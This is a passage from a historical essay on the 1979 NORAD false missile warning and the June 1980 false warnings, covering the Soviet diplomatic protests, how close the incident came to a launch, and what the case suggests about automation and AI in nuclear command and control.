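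In his own short draft, Shulman called Brezhnev's concern understandable, said that press accounts had been incomplete and therefore misleading, and maintained that the safeguards had worked. He agreed that there should be no errors in such matters but conceded nothing about American control of American forces, the point the Pentagon most wanted to defend.

Brzezinski's position is less clear. The Archive says he took charge of the reply together with the Pentagon, and a hard line would have fit his reputation. But when Odom told him that Shulman opposed sending any reply because there was no reason to overload diplomatic channels with another protest, Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside this. He may have preferred silence to a quarrel even if he did not share Shulman's sympathy for the Soviet complaint.

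By 21 November officials had drafted an alternative to the sharper text, but Vance approved the sharper one by mistake. Shulman and others at the State Department and on the National Security Council staff considered it "gratuitously insulting". Vance reportedly disliked it too, but did not want to reopen the question, so his advisers settled for having someone more junior deliver it.

Odom was right that Moscow would use the incident in public, as TASS had already begun to do, but the Soviet concern may also have been real. Soviet diplomats kept raising the subject after NATO approved the missiles on 12 December, which is hard to explain if the November message was meant only to influence that vote. After the false warnings of June 1980, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised them with the American ambassador in Moscow, and Dobrynin asked the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, about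 them on 16 June.

### What Washington told its allies and Moscow

The Dutch defence ministry urgently requested information because it expected a question in parliament on 15 November, and the Pentagon gave the Dutch attaché the gist the day before. A parliamentary question in Denmark followed. On 28 November the State Department sent NATO governments a cable headed *TNF* (1979), for the "theatre nuclear forces" that the alliance was about to vote on. It supplied talking points about the alarm and warned that the Soviets might use the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons.

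In his memo to Carter, Brown had praised the system's responsiveness, its safeguards against hasty action and a design that let human judgment override computer mistakes. The cable's talking points repeated this praise in nearly the same words and described the procedures to the allies as "effective, fast and correct". They left out Brown's statements that the incident "causes me real concern" and that "mistakes were made".

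According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan found an error in the cable, which stated that the fighters had taken off "because of an alert prior to that time". Sagan objected that there had been no earlier alert. But the cable's previous sentence states that all commands had identified the data as false in less than six minutes, so "prior to that time" may mean before the six minutes were up. On that reading, the cable was clumsy but accurate. Still, a diplomat in Copenhagen could easily have understood it as Sagan did and concluded that the fighters had taken off because of something other than the false warning.

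The omission of the airborne command post is more serious. The cable to the allies mentioned the fighters but not that this aircraft had taken off too, which they would surely have wanted to know.

On 4 December, three weeks after Dobrynin's visit, Robert Barry, an official in the State Department's European bureau, delivered the US reply to Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, the second-ranking diplomat at the Soviet embassy. Brezhnev had addressed Carter personally, but the reply was not a message from Carter to Brezhnev. It kept the phrase "inaccurate and unacceptable" and repeated that US strategic forces were under reliable control, but did not address the demand that there be no errors.

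The Soviet embassy's chargé d'affaires responded with an unsigned paper, which the department cabled to Moscow on 19 December. The Soviets wrote that they did not consider the American answer satisfactory, and that they had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern", not to start a polemic. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan a few days later, and the exchange seems to have ended there.

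### Which of Brezhnev's claims were right

Brezhnev was right that American systems had falsely signalled a missile attack. He was also right that forces had reacted, if by "appropriate means" he meant the fighters and the airborne command post. He did not make Wright's claim that missile and bomber crews had been alerted, which the official record contradicts.

Brezhnev's most damaging complaint was that the leaders had not known, and it was largely correct. Carter's note on Brown's memo confirms that the president had not been told. The case of the secretary of defense is less well documented, but Hart assumed when he questioned NORAD that Brown had not been told either, and the briefers defended the decision without denying it. Brezhnev was wrong to add that no other responsible officials had been informed, since responsible officers at the NMCC, SAC and NORAD had handled the warning from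 the start. If the American reply had any factual basis for the word "inaccurate", it was probably this error. But by the time Barry delivered that reply, Carter had very likely already written that he should have been told immediately.

Brezhnev's remark about the precipice was a judgment. It treated the fact that Carter had not been told as proof of danger, but the officers had not told him because they did not believe the warning. Brezhnev also claimed to know more about who was to blame than anyone did, since NORAD's own inquiry could not decide between human and computer error. He did have a point that people had chosen to test an unfinished system while it was in operational use.

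No warning system could meet Brezhnev's demand for complete certainty. Shulman would have agreed to it as an aim, but the official reply did not address it. Brown addressed it privately after the failures of June 1980, when he warned Carter that an unrelated fault might one day cause another false alarm.

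## How near a miss it was, and what it shows about automation

A near miss is an event that caused no disaster but would have if a few more things had gone differently. The argument that 9 November 1979 was a near miss rests on four premises: a convincing false warning reached the command posts, people had only minutes to judge it, their checks failed or might easily have seemed to confirm it, and the president would then have ordered a launch.

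PBS, drawing on Geoffrey Forden of MIT, said that American and Russian missile crews have each twice come close to launching because of false warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes American crews strapping themselves into their chairs on the morning of the 1979 alarm and preparing mentally to fire.

### Which premises held

NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, but officers at SAC and the NMCC began to recognize that it was in less than a minute.

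A president would have had little time to decide how to respond. As part of a model of inadvertent nuclear war, *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates that a US president would most likely have 15 to 20 minutes to decide about a reported ICBM attack, depending on the launch policy. For submarine missiles, its best estimates range from almost no time to just over three minutes. The test scenario included more than 200 submarine missiles, so the shorter times would have applied.

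The checks worked because the satellites and radars were operating and their data contradicted NORAD's display. The display would have misled the officers at SAC and the NMCC only if their direct feeds from those sensors had failed or shown a similar attack.

No one reached the point of deciding whether to launch. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the US war plan had since 1 October 1979 included an option to launch Minuteman missiles after warning of an attack but before the first warhead landed. No one knows whether Carter would have used it. Barrett and colleagues had little evidence either when they estimated the probability, *p*, that a leader who received a mistaken warning would launch. For periods of low tension they had one case, Russia's reaction to a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, which ended without a launch. They first assumed that every value of *p* was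 equally likely, and updating on that case gave the distribution *f*(*p*) = 2(1 − *p*), with an average of one in three. For a crisis they had no cases, so they left every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The one in three mostly reflects the starting assumption and is not an estimate of how Carter would have behaved.

The launch-centre scene that Forden and colleagues describe is plausible, but the crews still needed an order from a president who did not know there was an alarm. At the other extreme, an opinion piece in Warrior Maven calls near-miss claims greatly exaggerated, citing Senators Hart and Goldwater. The senators wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war, but they were writing about the false warnings of June 1980, not November 1979.

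Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, gave a more careful judgment in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985). He told Congress that after several false warnings American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". A premature reaction is a much smaller step than a launch. On the evidence, the November alarm came fairly close to causing an unnecessary alert of nuclear forces but was much further from causing a war.

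### Brown's defence and his critics

Brown found the incident reassuring on the whole. In the memo that Odom forwarded, he told Carter that a "freak incident" had severely stressed the system and that the redundant warning paths had given officers the basis for correct decisions. He stressed that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". The false warnings of June 1980 worried him more, and the headline of the National Security Archive's 2020 collection quotes him telling Carter that the situation was "very serious". He still maintained that human safeguards left no chance of irretrievable action.

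Brown's argument is largely right about the November alarm but weaker as a prediction, because the officers rejected the warning under fairly easy conditions. Wright lists some of them: relations with Moscow were not in crisis, communications with the radars worked, and no unrelated missile launch added confusion.

Scott Sagan argues, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that a false warning could have been much more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation. He also treats the incidents of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in complex systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned for. In his view, officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, and so persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof once they had dealt with that cause.

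The record supports Sagan best on this last point, since test data was mistaken for real data again within four months of Brown's assurance that it could not be. But the Air Force did pay for a separate test facility, which an organisation would not do if it blamed everything on one careless technician. Sagan's argument about a crisis is harder to test because, as far as the public record shows, the United States has never had an alarm like November's during a crisis.

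Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of US alert practices, was more concerned with the war plan. He argued that the option to launch under attack weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had occurred. His objection is especially strong for a false alarm, because a plan to launch before the first impact gives up evidence that the warning is false. A president who waited would have seen the predicted arrival times of the submarine missiles pass without an explosion, and would have known that at least that part of the warning was false.

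Odom had made a related objection a few weeks before the alarm. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that American ICBMs were under attack, and that the option was aimed mostly at Soviet silos that would already be empty. He wanted Brzezinski to ask Brown to withdraw it. But Brown supported the option, having argued in 1970 that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the Minuteman fields risky and unattractive to Moscow. The option left less time for the human judgment that Brown relied on to catch false warnings.

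A 1981 Pentagon report said that if submarine missiles struck first, they might hit the American command system three and a half minutes after the first one broke the surface. No combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send a launch order that quickly. This makes a successful launch under a real attack unlikely, but it does not protect against a false alarm, because the command system would be intact and could still send the order.

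Kimball and Wright conclude that the United States should give up the option of launching on warning, since its submarines would survive to retaliate. Wright calculated in 2015 that losing all 450 American ICBMs would still leave about 1,050 warheads at sea. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* accepted that no such system could be completely reliable, but warned opponents not to base their whole case on technical faults, because the dispute was also political. That seems right. False warnings are a reason not to launch quickly, but how strong a reason depends on how much one thinks the option adds to deterrence.

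### A coincidence worked through

Sagan's coincident missile test invites a rough calculation, which is illustrative only. Suppose the 78 possible-threat conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted for 1979 lasted ten minutes each and fell at random through the year. A six-minute false alarm would overlap with one if the conference began at any time between ten minutes before the alarm started and the moment it ended, a window of 16 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of an overlap is about

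78 × 16 / 525,600 ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24%.

Other reasonable inputs give figures of a similar size. Barrett and colleagues took 3.5 minutes as the most likely average length of a conference, which lowers the chance to 0.14%. They also cited annual totals of between 43 and 255 conferences for 1977 to 1983, and 255 ten-minute conferences would raise the chance to 0.78%.

Most real detections that coincided with the false alarm would not have confirmed a mass attack. A single test missile, or a natural heat source resembling one, would not have looked like more than a thousand launches. The Soviet exercise of March 1980 would have been a more awkward coincidence, because its four submarine missiles were real. The officers would still have seen only four launches on the direct feeds, compared with more than 200 on NORAD's display. But they could not have said that the sensors showed nothing, and explaining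 the discrepancy would have taken time they might not have had.

The assumption that the events are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. Engineers at McDonnell Douglas made the same assumption in a study of launch on warning that the National Security Archive has published, and called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". That may be nearly true of sensor faults in quiet times, but in a crisis both sides move forces and hold exercises, and officers have more reason to expect an attack.

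NORAD's rules made this worse. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account, in which NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. During a crisis, intelligence of a likely attack would already supply one of the two, so a false alarm from a single kind of sensor could supply the other. Blair also reported that NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a positive sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. If one of the satellites or radars that counted against the November warning had failed during a crisis, the outage could have counted as evidence for the warning.

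### Whether Moscow might have reacted

The precautions that a false warning set off could also be dangerous. After the June 1980 incidents, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and start a "chain reaction". An unnamed official would not rule it out, saying only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

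The Soviet missile force could probably have launched quickly. State Department analysts had told the White House that as much as 70 per cent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes from normal readiness. The Russian-forces specialist Pavel Podvig has suggested, however, that the equipment needed for this may have arrived only in the early 1980s. Blair (2014) wrote that Moscow followed the American lead in adopting an "accident-prone" policy of launch on warning. But the policy depended on better Soviet warning systems, which also seem to have become good enough only around the early 1980s.

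The danger on 9 November itself looks small. Soviet officers would have had to notice ten fighters and one command aircraft within minutes and take them for preparations to attack, and no available document shows that they noticed anything before newspapers reported the alarm. The danger would have been greater if a bomber force had taken off during a confrontation. Each side might then have read the other's precautions as evidence of an attack, and real military activity would have seemed to confirm a warning that began as a computer fault.

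### The test of June 1980

Seven months later, a different fault tested what the command posts had learned. Early on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered all alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed ICBMs, and later the NMCC's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

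The officers had good reasons to disbelieve the warning, since the sensors had detected nothing and the displays were erratic. The NMCC's duty officer nevertheless convened a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, this was mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference started routine precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming.

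A faulty 46-cent chip caused the later false alarm. It was in the device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack report to check that the lines were open, so the digits the chip corrupted appeared as missile counts. The repairs made after November could not have prevented this alarm, because the fault had nothing to do with testing software on the live system.

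On 6 June NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. Some SAC crews started their engines a second time. The search for the cause of the first false warning had produced the second, which is a reason to be careful about treating false warnings as random events.

Some things had improved since November. No fighters took off in June. The president's airborne command post taxied into position on 3 June, but a senior watch officer held it on the ground, according to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon. The command posts then opened a special secure telephone link so that people could override false computer data at once. The link was to stay in use until a review of the system was complete. On 6 June the incident stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference and the command aircraft did not move,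 according to a White House memo from that day.

The nuclear forces' response, however, was larger than in November. Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start engines as prudent, because bombers would have only minutes to escape a real attack and starting their engines does not commit them to a bombing mission. They worried more that a real attack would be mishandled, and the confusion on 3 June led them to ask whether the same officers could have handled one if stray data had come first.

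That concern limits how sceptical a warning system can safely be, but it hardly justifies alerting the bomber force because of one uncorroborated display. SAC did not tell its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers, under most conditions, until after June 1980. That comparison had shown the November alarm to be false, but SAC had not made it a rule. NORAD also changed the format of its line-checking messages, added error-detecting codes, and installed an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out.

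By 1985 NORAD had dealt with the particular faults of 1979 and 1980, Bowsher reported, but "false events have not stopped". NORAD had added equipment that could bypass 427M if part of that system failed, but the unsuitable Honeywell computers were still in use. The Pentagon had promised replacements by 1987 and now expected them in 1992 at the earliest. The computers at NORAD and the other command posts also processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had removed about half of the differences.

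Bowsher also mentioned that a loss of commercial power could shut down Cheyenne Mountain's system for five or six minutes, until the secondary supply came on. A remedy was due in November 1985. Such an outage would have lasted about as long as the whole 1979 alarm, and if Blair was right about NORAD's crisis rules, an unexplained loss of warning data during a crisis might itself have looked like the start of an attack.

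### The case in arguments about AI

Several writers now use the alarm in arguments about AI in nuclear command. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay on the ethics of AI in nuclear decisions, lists it with the Soviet false warning of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as evidence that the human role is irreplaceable. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* bases its case only on the 1983 warning. In September of that year, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, reported a malfunction when satellites signalled American launches, although protocol required him to report the alarm to his superiors.

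Unlike Petrov's false alarm, the alarm of 9 November 1979 is better evidence for independent sensors than for human intuition. Petrov later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. The same reasoning would have misled the American officers, because the simulated attack had well over a thousand. They rejected it because it conflicted with readings from other instruments, and a fairly simple program with access to the same feeds could have flagged the conflict. In June 1980, SAC's controller followed a rule to alert the bombers, much as a machine might have, which shows the risk of relying on human presence alone.

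*Epic Incidents of History*, a set of slides by Travaglini published by USENIX, draws lessons for software engineers from the false alarm. In this reconstruction, officers had trouble connecting a tape labelled as test data and tried another that had no such label. A line carrying satellite data then faltered, and the device playing the tape was connected through a backup path. The last genuine message was numbered 001 and the tape began at 002, so the simulation seems to have passed as the next report. NORAD's investigators never reproduced the failure. Travaglini also claims that officials "almost" retaliated, which the documents do not support. But if the reconstruction is right, a missing label and a coincidence in numbering were enough to make a simulation look real, and automated warning systems need stronger safeguards when they are tested on live equipment.

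Shared data paths are the other problem that applies directly to automation today. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon programme to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services, in which AI would organise and analyse incoming data. One of the programme's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. If every commander sees a picture assembled by the same software, their agreement will confirm as little as the command posts' agreement did in November 1979. Each commander would need some way to see data that the software had not processed.

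*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reports the current American commitments on AI and nuclear weapons. Congress stated in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the same year, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions. Cotton's wording is useful because it covers the information behind a decision as well as its execution. However, a human in the loop who can see only the final assessment cannot check it.

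Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note the argument that better AI systems could also help by giving leaders earlier and more accurate warning, and so more time. In their own experiments, they asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to consider Russian nuclear threats during an invasion of Estonia. They found some evidence, not entirely consistent, that a threat to launch automatically was more credible or effective than one that left the decision to people. A government might therefore have a less comfortable reason to want automation, which is that it is hard to stop.

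How such a system responded to a false warning would depend on what it was designed to detect. The Soviet Perimeter system, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, checked for signs of actual nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the leadership, and then passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. A test scenario on a warning display would not have met those conditions. A system designed to launch on the warning itself would have been far more vulnerable to a false alarm.

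*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a case in which automation did act. During the Iraq war of 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. SAC's officers had about as long to doubt NORAD's display in 1979, but they had a second set of data in front of them and no weapon was about to fire by itself. Their success does not show that operators will generally overrule a machine in time.

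The November alarm also doesn't show how an AI system would have judged the attack, because no computer was used to make that judgement. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre asking what training data exist for nuclear war. Since there has never been a large nuclear exchange, developers would have to rely heavily on simulations, and the false attack of 1979 was a simulation designed to look real. A system trained on such material might have classified the false attack as real, or it might have immediately detected that the satellites had reported no launches. The outcome would depend on what data its designers gave it and how they trained it to handle contradictory evidence.
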